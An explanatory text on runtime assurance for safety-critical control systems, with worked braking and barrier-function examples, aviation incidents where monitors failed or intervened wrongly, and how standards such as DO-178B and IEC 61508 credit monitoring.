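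The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. This makes the method attractive for neural networks. The quality of the primary controller still matters, because a bad one would keep triggering the switch, and the system would be safe but perform no better than its backup.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example from aviation. Its secondary control laws derive from those of the 747, which airlines had used for over 25 years, and he says the more sophisticated normal laws should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary laws can handle. However, the triggers Boeing's engineers describe for switching to the secondary laws are failures such as the loss of airspeed data. The 777 clearly has the two controllers of a Simplex system, but it may not have the switching rule.

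### When the train must brake

Suppose a train is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s. Its backup controller applies the brakes, which slow it by at least 1 m/s² and so stop it within 200 metres. The time between checks and the delay before the brakes act add up to 1.5 seconds.

The train will not necessarily hold a constant speed during those 1.5 seconds. Because nobody has verified the primary controller, the decision logic has to assume the worst command it could give, which is to accelerate at the motors' limit of 0.5 m/s²:

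1. In 1.5 seconds the train travels 20 × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 1.5² = 30.6 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 20.75 m/s.
3. From that speed, it needs 20.75²/(2 × 1) = 215.3 metres to stop.

The switch must therefore come about 246 metres before the obstacle. Any further uncertainty increases this distance:

| What the decision logic allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay, braking at 1 m/s² | 230 m |
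| Acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² during the delay | 246 m |
| Also, braking of only 0.8 m/s² | 300 m |
| Also, a true speed up to 0.4 m/s above the measured one, and a position error of up to 5 m | 316 m |

A train that switches at 316 metres stops 86 metres short of the obstacle if the measurements are exact, the train holds its speed during the delay and the brakes achieve 1 m/s². The decision logic cannot predict this in advance. Better sensors, or brakes with a higher guaranteed minimum deceleration, would let the primary controller stay in charge longer.

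*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general version of this calculation. Engineers set limits on the possible disturbances and predict a set of paths rather than a single one, and every path in the set must stay safe. The guarantee holds only while the real disturbances stay within those limits.

### Finding the region

For a train on a straight track, the recoverable region follows from the formula for stopping distance, but most machines have no formula this simple.

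One method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that never rises while the backup controller is in charge. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction behaves in this way. Hobbs and colleagues give an example that describes a weight on a spring. Its displacement x and velocity y must both stay between −1 and 1, and the backup controller gives it an acceleration of −x − y. They use the function

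V = 1.2x² + 0.2xy + 1.1y²

Under the backup controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2y². This rate is never positive, so if V is at most 1 when the backup takes over, it stays at most 1. Both x and y are within their limits whenever V is at most 1. All these states are therefore recoverable, and the decision logic only has to calculate V and compare it with 1.

This test leaves out some recoverable states. If the weight is at rest at x = 0.95, the backup controller will bring it back without exceeding either limit. But V is 1.083 there, so the decision logic classifies the state as unrecoverable.

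Another method, reachability analysis, calculates all the states a system could enter from a given starting state. Clark and colleagues show the results for two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One of them can fly straight on, turn left or turn right. For each choice, the analysis finds the relative positions that would lead to a conflict. At least one choice is safe unless the aircraft's relative position is in all three sets.

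No algorithm can do this analysis exactly for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete mode changes, so engineers often use approximations. An approximation that includes states the system cannot reach makes the decision logic switch earlier than necessary, while one that omits reachable states may make it switch too late.

Calculating the region in advance becomes impractical for systems with many variables. The decision logic can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, starting from the state that the primary controller's next command would produce. The simulated path must avoid every hazard and end in a state the system can maintain, such as being parked for a car or flying in a safe circle for an aircraft. If a new simulation finds no safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. Even the program that proposes the paths therefore need not be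 verified, as long as the check on them is. However, prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path.

The region can also involve quantities other than position and speed. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that must never run out of power. It has no map, so its backup controller retraces its route to the last charging station it passed. The rover turns back if its battery may not cover the total of the most energy it could use before the next check (2.0 units), the energy to undo that movement (2.0), the energy to turn round (1.5) and the energy to retrace the route so far. In one run, it turned back with 29.07 units out of 100 and reached the charger with 0.07. The simulation assumed perfect sensing and movement. A real rover would need a larger reserve, which the rule provides for by increasing the energy estimate for the return journey.

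Phan and colleagues also use this kind of rule to enforce a deadline. The rover switches to its backup when it might otherwise run out of time to visit its remaining targets.

### What the backup needs

The proof assumes that the backup controller and the decision logic will run when needed. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the primary controller cannot corrupt either of them, that both run on time, and that the backup works correctly despite the faults the design allows for. If all the programs share a processor, a primary controller stuck in a loop could leave the others no time to run. Sha's group therefore worked on putting the verified part on a separate reconfigurable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it.

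The decision logic also needs reliable information about the system's state. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory at the University of Illinois where computer-controlled cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw applied Simplex to the camera system that located them. The camera software also reports a confidence level for each car's location, and a car stops if that level is too low. In trials, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

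Runtime assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the whole job or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

### Adjusting commands instead of switching

A switch can only choose between the two controllers, so near the edge of the recoverable region, a train either does what the primary controller commands or brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with filters that change each command only as much as safety requires.

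These filters commonly use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a train that is d metres from an obstacle, travels at v m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² without delay, a suitable function is

h = 2d − v²

At 20 m/s and 200 metres, h is zero, and the train can only just stop. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

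If k is 0.1 per second, h may fall by no more than a tenth of its current value per second. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and it never becomes negative. When the train accelerates at u, h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u), so the rule becomes

u ≤ kh/(2v) − 1

For a train travelling at 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
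|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 600 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 400 m | 400 | 0 |
| 300 m | 200 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 200 m | 0 | −1 m/s² |

If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² at 500 metres, the filter lets it through. At 300 metres, the filter changes the same command to braking at 0.5 m/s². A switch would not intervene until 200 metres, and would then brake fully. Raising k to 0.2 would let the train hold its speed at 300 metres but require harder braking later.

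When a machine has several motors, many commands may be safe, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the one closest to the primary controller's. Filtering avoids the abrupt changes of switching, which can wear out machinery and alarm passengers, but it takes more computing. Engineers also have to find a function h for which a safe command always exists, and this can be as hard as finding a recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Both kept it within similar limits, and the filter was slightly more cautious.

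### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 fighter in autumn 2014, works like a Simplex system with a human pilot as the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety margin. If the two meet, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.

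In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, who was flying nearby, called on him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS was designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. It therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for its recovery manoeuvre, or when a system it depends on has failed. If it acted on data from a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

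In each of these situations, the system does not protect the pilot. But Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection altogether.

To find out which activations pilots would consider unnecessary, researchers ran a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then counted an activation as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,350 feet.

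This leaves the designers a window of 1.5 seconds. Any safety margin for errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path makes the system act earlier, so the combined margins have to fit inside the window. A train can stop 86 metres early with little disruption, but a fighter pilot who flies low on purpose would not tolerate such caution. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller margins and less protection, and they can also switch the system off.

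Avoiding one hazard can lead an aircraft into another. An F-16 that pulls up to avoid the ground might hit an aircraft above it. One solution is to combine the two collision-avoidance systems to choose a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but the combined system takes longer and costs much more to develop. Another is to keep the monitors separate and respond to the most urgent hazard first. This makes each part easier to verify, but the aircraft might enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. The ASTM F3269 standard describes an arrangement with several recovery functions.

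### Handing control back

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft dives again, the system can act again. If a software or sensor fault persists, however, returning control too soon can make a system switch back and forth between controllers.

*Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, by Wong, Schierman and colleagues, describes a monitor that switched between two controllers in a simulation of a jet engine at NASA's Glenn Research Center. The primary controller estimated the engine's thrust and controlled it directly. The backup, a conventional controller, regulated a pressure ratio. The monitor switched to the backup if a value such as fan speed or the estimated margin against a compressor stall passed its limit, and switched back after one second without a violation.

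The researchers then made the fan-speed sensor read 500 revolutions per minute too low. The monitor switched to the backup after about four seconds, while the engine was speeding up. The backup brought the values within their limits, so the monitor returned control to the primary controller, which broke a limit again about a second later. This cycle continued for most of the run and made the fan speed oscillate.

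The monitor had treated the backup's good performance as a sign that the fault had gone. Wong and colleagues improved the result by also monitoring the differences between the sensor readings and an engine model's predictions. These differences usually stayed above their 1% limit while the sensor was faulty, whichever controller was in charge. The system returned to the primary controller only twice in that run. The researchers suggest that the backup could also take over permanently after three or four switches.

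A backup controller that never returns control must be able to complete the remaining tasks. Hobbs and colleagues call this a reversionary controller, as distinct from a recovery controller, which deals with an emergency and then returns control. Rolling level and pulling up keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground but does not land it. A backup that could also navigate, avoid other aircraft and land would be far more complex and much harder to verify.

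## When the monitor stays silent or intervenes wrongly

A monitor can fail through a missed intervention, when it does not act on a real hazard, or a wrongful intervention, when it acts when there is no hazard or its action creates one. Moving the point at which a monitor acts tends to make one error rarer and the other more common. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system therefore had to decide how many needless pull-ups pilots would tolerate.

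Suppose a protection system closes the feed to a chemical vessel when the pressure reading reaches a threshold. In normal batches, the highest reading averages 12 bar. In runaway reactions, the last reading at which closing the feed would still help averages 16 bar. Both readings are normally distributed across batches, each with a standard deviation of 1 bar.

| Threshold | Normal batches stopped, per 10,000 | Runaway reactions missed, per 10,000 |
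|---|---|---|
| 13 bar | 1,587 | 13 |
| 14 bar | 228 | 228 |
| 15 bar | 13 | 1,587 |

Normal batches are far more common than runaways, so even a threshold that seems a fair compromise, such as 14 bar, stops many good batches. If one batch in 10,000 runs away, the system stops more than 200 good batches for every runaway it catches, and the operators may stop trusting it. At 15 bar it stops only 13, but misses about one runaway in six. More accurate sensors and a steadier process can reduce both errors at once. If they halved the standard deviations, a threshold of 14 bar would produce less than one error of either kind per 10,000.

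### Eight hours without a warning

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel in the tanks that feed its engines. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), the automatic transfer of fuel into those tanks stopped about three hours after take-off. Almost eight hours later, engine 1 ran dry, and within minutes engine 4 began to lose power. The commander kept engine 4 running by opening the valves that let the engines share fuel. The aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel on board and landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

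The crew should have received five warnings. The first was due within minutes of the failure, and the last was due when engine 1's tank was down to 1,000 kg, half an hour before it ran dry. All five had to come from whichever of the two fuel computers was in control, and that computer had probably lost both of its data lines to the warning system.

Separate circuits also provided a backup warning, signalling when the tank fell to somewhere between 704 and 840 kg. At the engine's rate of consumption, this would have given the crew more than 20 minutes' notice. But the warning computers acted on the signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and they disregarded it because the second one was still sending fuel quantities. The rule was based on the false assumption that the crew would get a low-fuel warning as long as one fuel computer was working, when only the computer in charge could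 send one.

The second computer should have taken charge, but the choice depended on how the computers rated their own health, from 0 (best) to 7. A computer that had lost both data lines could rate 3 or 4, while one whose two internal processors had disagreed rated 5. A computer that could not send commands could therefore outrank one that could. The investigators thought the second computer probably had the worse rating, but could not confirm it because each computer stored only its last eight faults, and later faults had overwritten the earliest ones.

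They also found a programming error in the installed version of the software. A further processor in each fuel computer was supposed to shut the computer down if it failed to send a low-fuel warning, but the error had removed this ability.

False alarms had made the fuel computers' real faults easier to dismiss. Crews could expect a fault message from these computers on about half of their flights, mostly because the clocks of the two processors drifted apart. The usual response was a reset, and Airbus had told airlines that no further investigation was needed if the reset worked. On this flight, a fault message appeared shortly after take-off and the reset failed, but the crew saw no additional cause for concern.

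Airbus later changed the system so that the backup signal could trigger the warning regardless of the state of the fuel computers. European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners.

### The accelerometer that came back

In August 2005, a monitor failed inside the unit that measures a Boeing 777's motion, and the aircraft suffered an upset near Perth, WA. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) explains that the unit had six accelerometers and software to exclude any that failed. The fifth accelerometer failed in June 2001 and began to give high readings, so the software excluded it. When the sixth failed four years later, the software excluded that one but started using the fifth again.

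The aircraft, registered 9M-MRG, pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The displays showed it close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth without injuries to anyone on board.

The software had lost its information about the first failure because it reset whenever the power was turned off and on, and it did not read the maintenance computer's record. Goodloe and Pike think the designers wanted to keep maintenance separate from the functions needed in flight. That is usually sensible, but here it left the monitor without the information it needed about the first failure.

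Rushby blames the assumption that at most one accelerometer would be faulty. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau instead describes a latent software error, which testing had missed because the requirements did not include this sequence of events. Double failures were rare, but the manufacturer found four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed. None of these had produced false output, probably because accelerometers usually output zero when they fail, not a high value.

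The error had been in every version of the software, but other functions suppressed its effect until a 1998 revision. From then on, the software could also readmit a part that had recovered from a brief fault. Readmission avoids discarding good parts but makes it easier for a bad one to return.

Another check kept the upset from being worse. The flight computers compared some of the unit's data with data from a separate backup unit, which limited the false values. Boeing had concluded from its analysis during development that the outputs this check guarded against could not occur, but kept the check anyway.

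### Real readings rejected, false readings accepted

A monitor that judges whether data are plausible can make both errors. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset when their electronic flight displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40° per second and, in Rushby's account, the display system treated any rate that high as a fault in the data and reset a data bus.

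An aircraft rolling at 40° per second is upside down in four and a half seconds. No airline pilot would roll that fast on purpose, so the rule would have worked well on ordinary flights. The assumption behind it was false only in the kind of emergency in which the pilots most needed their instruments. Rushby uses the case to show that a local remedy can be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to correct. He would prefer a response that takes the whole aircraft into account, such as switching the 777's autopilot to another source of air data.

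False data passed the check on Qantas Flight 72. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false values. Many of them probably arose when the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another. Some were false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers use this angle to prevent a stall.

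The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from those of the other two units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single brief spike but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first.

Suppose the true angle is 2° and unit 1 briefly reports 50°. The computers detect the difference and keep using 2° for 1.2 seconds. If unit 1 has returned to normal by then, the spike does no harm. If it reports 50° again at that moment, the computers average the two readings and get (50 + 2)/2 = 26°, far beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls. They then push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. The rule worked for isolated spikes, but its designers had not fully considered frequent ones. The counter in a command and monitor pair has a similar weakness if it resets after every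 good comparison.

The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

### When an aircraft counts as landed

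An enforcer can also do harm by blocking an action. Reverse thrust and spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing, help an airliner stop, but either can be disastrous in the air. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Airliners therefore have interlocks that allow these devices to work only on the ground.

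On the Airbus A320 that flew as Lufthansa Flight 2904, the spoilers could deploy on landing only if each main landing gear leg carried a load of about 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. Reverse thrust required the load on both legs. These rules depended on the aircraft pressing down on both legs or spinning up its wheels soon after landing.

On 14 September 1993, the crew approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Warned of wind shear, they flew faster than usual and with one wing low. The right wheels touched the runway first, about 770 metres from its start, and the left wheels about nine seconds and 750 metres later. Until then, the interlock blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust because the left leg carried too little load and the right wheels were sliding on the water without turning fast enough. The pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the end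 of the 2,800-metre runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The official Polish investigation mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also listed the design of the braking logic as a factor. Requiring a load on only one leg would have allowed earlier braking, but it would also have let a single faulty switch release the spoilers in flight.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

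Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS lowered the nose if the angle of attack became too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, and if the pilots corrected this with the trim switches, it could act again five seconds later.

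On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS was using read about 21° too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 triggered MCAS again, and 157 people died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a false activation as a trim problem and switch off the stabiliser's motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had included the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew had to deal with these alarms while the nose kept dropping.

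The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5° or more. It can also act only once each time the measured angle becomes too high. A single bad sensor is now much less likely to trigger MCAS wrongly. But the computers cannot determine which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, so a bad sensor can also disable MCAS when the aircraft really is approaching a stall.

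### Where the mistakes entered

Most of these monitors worked as specified, but the specifications rested on wrong assumptions. The displays on Flight 903 reset at the specified roll rate, and the Warsaw interlock correctly applied its definition of being on the ground. The 777 is harder to classify, because the investigators' account does not settle whether the programmers departed from the intended design or the design itself was incomplete. G-VATL had a mistaken backup rule, but also a programming error and a hardware or data fault that nobody could reproduce in later tests.

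The UK Health and Safety Executive found a similar pattern outside aviation. Its study *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, examined 34 incidents involving control systems and gave each a primary cause:

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
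| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

In 22 of the 34 incidents, the primary cause existed before the system entered service. The sample is so small that, even if the 34 had been chosen at random, the true share for specification could plausibly lie between about 29% and 61%. Assigning one primary cause also takes judgement. G-VATL could be classed under specification because of the backup rule, under implementation because of the programming error, or under maintenance because people had learned to reset the computers and carry on.

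Formal methods could have found some of these mistakes. For the 777, engineers could have modelled which accelerometers had failed and which ones the software excluded, and required that the software never use one it had already found faulty. A model checker would then have returned a counterexample in which the fifth accelerometer fails, the power goes off and on, and the sixth fails. But somebody would have had to include the power cycle in the model, and the testers had not thought of that combination either.

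For Qantas 72, engineers could have built a model in which one air-data unit could send any values at any time, as SIFT's designers did for faulty processors, and checked whether the unit could make the computers push the nose down. A search of the possible sequences should have found two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. For G-VATL, a search would have found the dangerous combination only if the model allowed a computer to lose some of its outputs while others kept working.

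Such broad fault models also produce many counterexamples that look physically impossible, and engineers have to decide which ones to dismiss. In its analysis, Boeing dismissed the false outputs that later occurred on the 777, but it kept the check anyway, which left the aircraft better protected.

Proof would have helped less with the other three. Engineers could have proved that the A300's displays reset at roll rates above 40° per second and that the A320's spoilers stayed down until its landing conditions were met. But they needed to know how fast an aircraft can roll in an upset and how it may touch down in a crosswind on a wet runway. Boeing knew without a model checker that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS on the 737 MAX, and accepted this because it expected the pilots to cope.

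### Interventions that nobody counts

Accident reports show how monitors fail but provide little evidence of how often, because investigators start from flights on which something went wrong. If the A330's computers reject a false reading and the flight continues normally, there is usually no investigation.

The Qantas report is unusual because it gives the number of hours flown. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of only one such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and considered the algorithm generally very effective. It also judged that the event fell within the frequency that certification allows for a failure of this severity. But a single event is weak evidence of a rate, and on the usual statistical assumptions the true rate could be anywhere from about one per billion hours to two per ten million. These figures also do not show how many false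 readings the computers handled correctly, so nobody can calculate what fraction they missed.

Wrongful interventions that cause no harm are also easy to overlook because they can go unrecorded. Before the G-VATL incident, a notice had told aircrew they no longer had to record a single fuel-computer fault in the technical log if a reset cleared it. The false alarms that led crews to discount the fuel computers were therefore missing from the log, which could have shown how common they were.

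## How standards give credit for monitoring

A monitor costs money to develop, and manufacturers would like to recover some of it by developing a function less rigorously when a trusted monitor guards it. Standards and regulators set how much less rigorous that development can be, and the allowance differs between aviation and the process industries.

### Grades of rigour

An assurance level is how much rigour a standard requires for a component, based on the harm its failure could cause. The aviation standards body RTCA (1992) defined five levels for airborne software in *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, better known as DO-178B. Rushby gives the failure rates that regulators tolerate for the most serious conditions, and the number of objectives that developers must meet at each level, which include reviews, tests and documents.

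| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience | no figure | 28 |
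| E | None | no figure | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only one objective, but someone other than the developer has to check 25 objectives at Level A, 14 at Level B and two at Level C.

The objectives describe how people develop software, and RTCA warns that developing it to a given level does not establish its failure rate. Engineers therefore can't put levels into a calculation as they can with hardware failure rates. Rushby argues that more evidence of correctness makes failures rarer because it makes the program more likely to be perfect, in the sense of having no dangerous faults. Nuclear engineers instead assume that the program is imperfect and test it until they can claim, typically, that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

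The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, defines its safety integrity levels (SILs) numerically. It uses one scale for systems that act only on demand, such as a plant shutdown system, and another for systems in continuous use.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
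| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate these figures for valves and relays. For software, they mostly choose techniques from the standard's tables, which list how strongly each technique is recommended at each SIL.

### An autopilot and its monitor

DO-178B covers safety monitoring in less than a page. If a monitor watches a function for failures that would contribute to a hazard, developers may lower the function's software level to the one associated with losing that function. Rushby explains that once the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the function's output, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function, which is often less serious.

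For example, an autopilot might push the nose down too close to the ground for the pilots to recover. That failure is catastrophic, so without a monitor the whole autopilot has to meet Level A. If the autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly by hand, which the safety assessment rates as major. The engineers add a monitor that disconnects the autopilot if it starts a dangerous descent. The autopilot's 50,000 lines of code can then be at Level C, and only the monitor's 1,000 lines have to meet Level A.

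RTCA attaches conditions to this reduction. The monitor's software must meet the level set by the worst failure of the function it guards, which here is Level A. Its designers must also show that it will detect the intended faults under all necessary conditions. A monitor that only compared each elevator command with a limit would miss a steady command just below the limit, which could steepen the descent over several seconds. This monitor should therefore also check the rate of descent. The failure that causes the hazard must also not disable the monitor or prevent the disconnection. If the autopilot dived because its radio altimeter read too high, a monitor that used the same altimeter might accept the dive.

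The engineers also have to count each disconnection by the monitor as a loss of the autopilot. Losing the autopilot is a major failure, so it may happen at most about once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor disconnects a healthy autopilot once in 20,000 hours, that is about five times the allowed rate. Relaxing the monitor's limits would reduce these wrongful disconnections, but the engineers would then have to show again that it detects every dangerous descent.

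Standards give no credit for a monitor that can only shut a function down if losing the function is as dangerous as its malfunction. An airliner that loses all control of its elevators may crash, so a monitor that can only disconnect the elevator computers leaves them at Level A. Adding a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, changes this because the aircraft no longer depends on the primary one. The monitor, the switch and the backup then all need Level A, but the primary controller can be at the level that matches the severity of switching to the backup.

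RTCA is more cautious about N-version programming. It says that the difference between two programs, and so the protection they give, usually can't be measured. Developers therefore usually add the second version after fully verifying the first. If the autopilot and its monitor run on the same processor, any software that separates them must also meet Level A.

### Allocating levels across an aircraft

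DO-178B sets no lower limit on how far monitoring can reduce a function's software level. If losing the function had no effect on safety, the standard's wording would allow Level E, which has no objectives, even if a malfunction could destroy the aircraft and only the monitor protected against it.

ARP4754A, SAE's 2010 guidance for developing aircraft systems, is stricter. It assigns levels first to functions and then to the hardware and software that implement them. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent functions, developers can assign Level A to one and at least Level C to the other, or Level B to both. For the autopilot, the first option gives the same result as DO-178B. The second would put the autopilot and its monitor at Level B, which might suit a company that already had a Level B autopilot. *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a web page by AFuzion, a company in this field,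 says that the 2023 revision added rigour and promotes model-based engineering.

These rules still leave much to judgement. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) finds relatively little guidance in the aviation literature on how architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements.

The lower limit of Level C matters for neural networks. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument implied by DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. At Level D, the argument covers whether the software's high-level requirements fit those of the system and whether the finished code meets them. A team could plausibly show this for a neural network by testing. Level C adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, but a network's weights do not come from such requirements. Even with a perfect monitor, a network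 that could cause a catastrophe would therefore be subject to an objective that nobody knows how to meet in the usual way.

### Protecting a plant from its own controller

Plant engineers get credit for monitoring in a different way. Ladkin's *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008) explains that the standard starts with a piece of equipment and its control system. If hazard analysis finds the risk too high, engineers add safety functions to reduce it. The control system itself need not be safety-related.

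In that case, IEC 61508 does not let engineers claim that the control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). They must support the rate they claim, for example with operating experience, and keep the control system separate from the safety functions. Under IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, an ordinary control system that helps prevent an accident can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

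Return to the chemical vessel with the shutdown valve, and suppose that the owner will tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years:

1. The engineers claim 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for the controller. A year has 8,760 hours, so they expect about 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or one in 11 years.
2. The protection system may therefore fail on at most 0.0001 / 0.088 of these occasions, or 0.11%. This is in the range for SIL 2.
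3. A valve that staff test once a year is jammed 1% of the time, so one valve is not enough.
4. Two valves are both jammed about 0.108% of the time if one jam in ten has a shared cause. This just meets the target but leaves almost nothing for failures of the sensor and logic unit.
5. Testing the valves twice a year cuts the figure to about 0.05%, and the sensor and logic unit can use the rest.

The owner could install a better controller, but could claim a lower failure rate for it only by developing it as a safety-related system. The owner could also install an unverified controller, with enough evidence for the claimed rate.

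Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station has a similar division. Littlewood and Rushby describe its main protection system as about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to claim it was perfect. Its required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻³. A much simpler system without software can also shut down the reactor.

IEC 61508 suits equipment that has a safe state. The standard defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains such a state. Ladkin points out that a car's airbag does not meet this definition, because the car is just as badly damaged whether or not the airbag works. He would call the airbag an "honorary safety function".

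He also criticises the standard's diagram of the development process for having only one stage for hazard analysis, near the beginning. At a level crossing, engineers can tell at that stage that the barriers might stay up when a train approaches. They can't ask what happens if someone cuts the cable between the train sensors and the processor until they have decided to put the two in different places. A monitor specified from the first analysis would not have a rule for a cut cable. The text of the standard allows further analyses, but Ladkin thinks they are inevitable at every stage.

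### The safety bag in the standards

The catalogue of techniques in IEC 61508-7 includes the safety bag, the arrangement used in Austria's ELEKTRA interlocking. The safety bag runs on a computer independent of the main one (IEC, 2000). If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either computer can bring the system back to a safe state. The safety bag's hardware and software must meet the appropriate safety integrity level (SIL).

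According to the IEC, the safety bag is meant to protect against mistakes in both the specification and the program, whereas N-version programming does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification.

*Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a page by the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes a monitor that runs on the same computer as the main program but in a separate partition, with a different specification and programming language. Risknowlogy considers this a credible safeguard for SIL 2 to 4. This design needs no second computer, but a fault in the shared processor or its power supply could stop both programs, so engineers need another way to detect such faults and put the system in its safe state.

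Railways had their own version of these rules in EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716. Ladkin notes that EN 50128 was based on IEC 61508 and took precedence over it for railway software. It also listed the safety bag among its techniques.

### Credit for proof

A small monitor at Level A is a good candidate for proof, but developers found it hard to get credit for proofs under DO-178B. They could propose an alternative to a required method if it served the same intent, but much of the guidance on verification explicitly mentioned tests. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, explains how formal methods can meet some of the standard's objectives.

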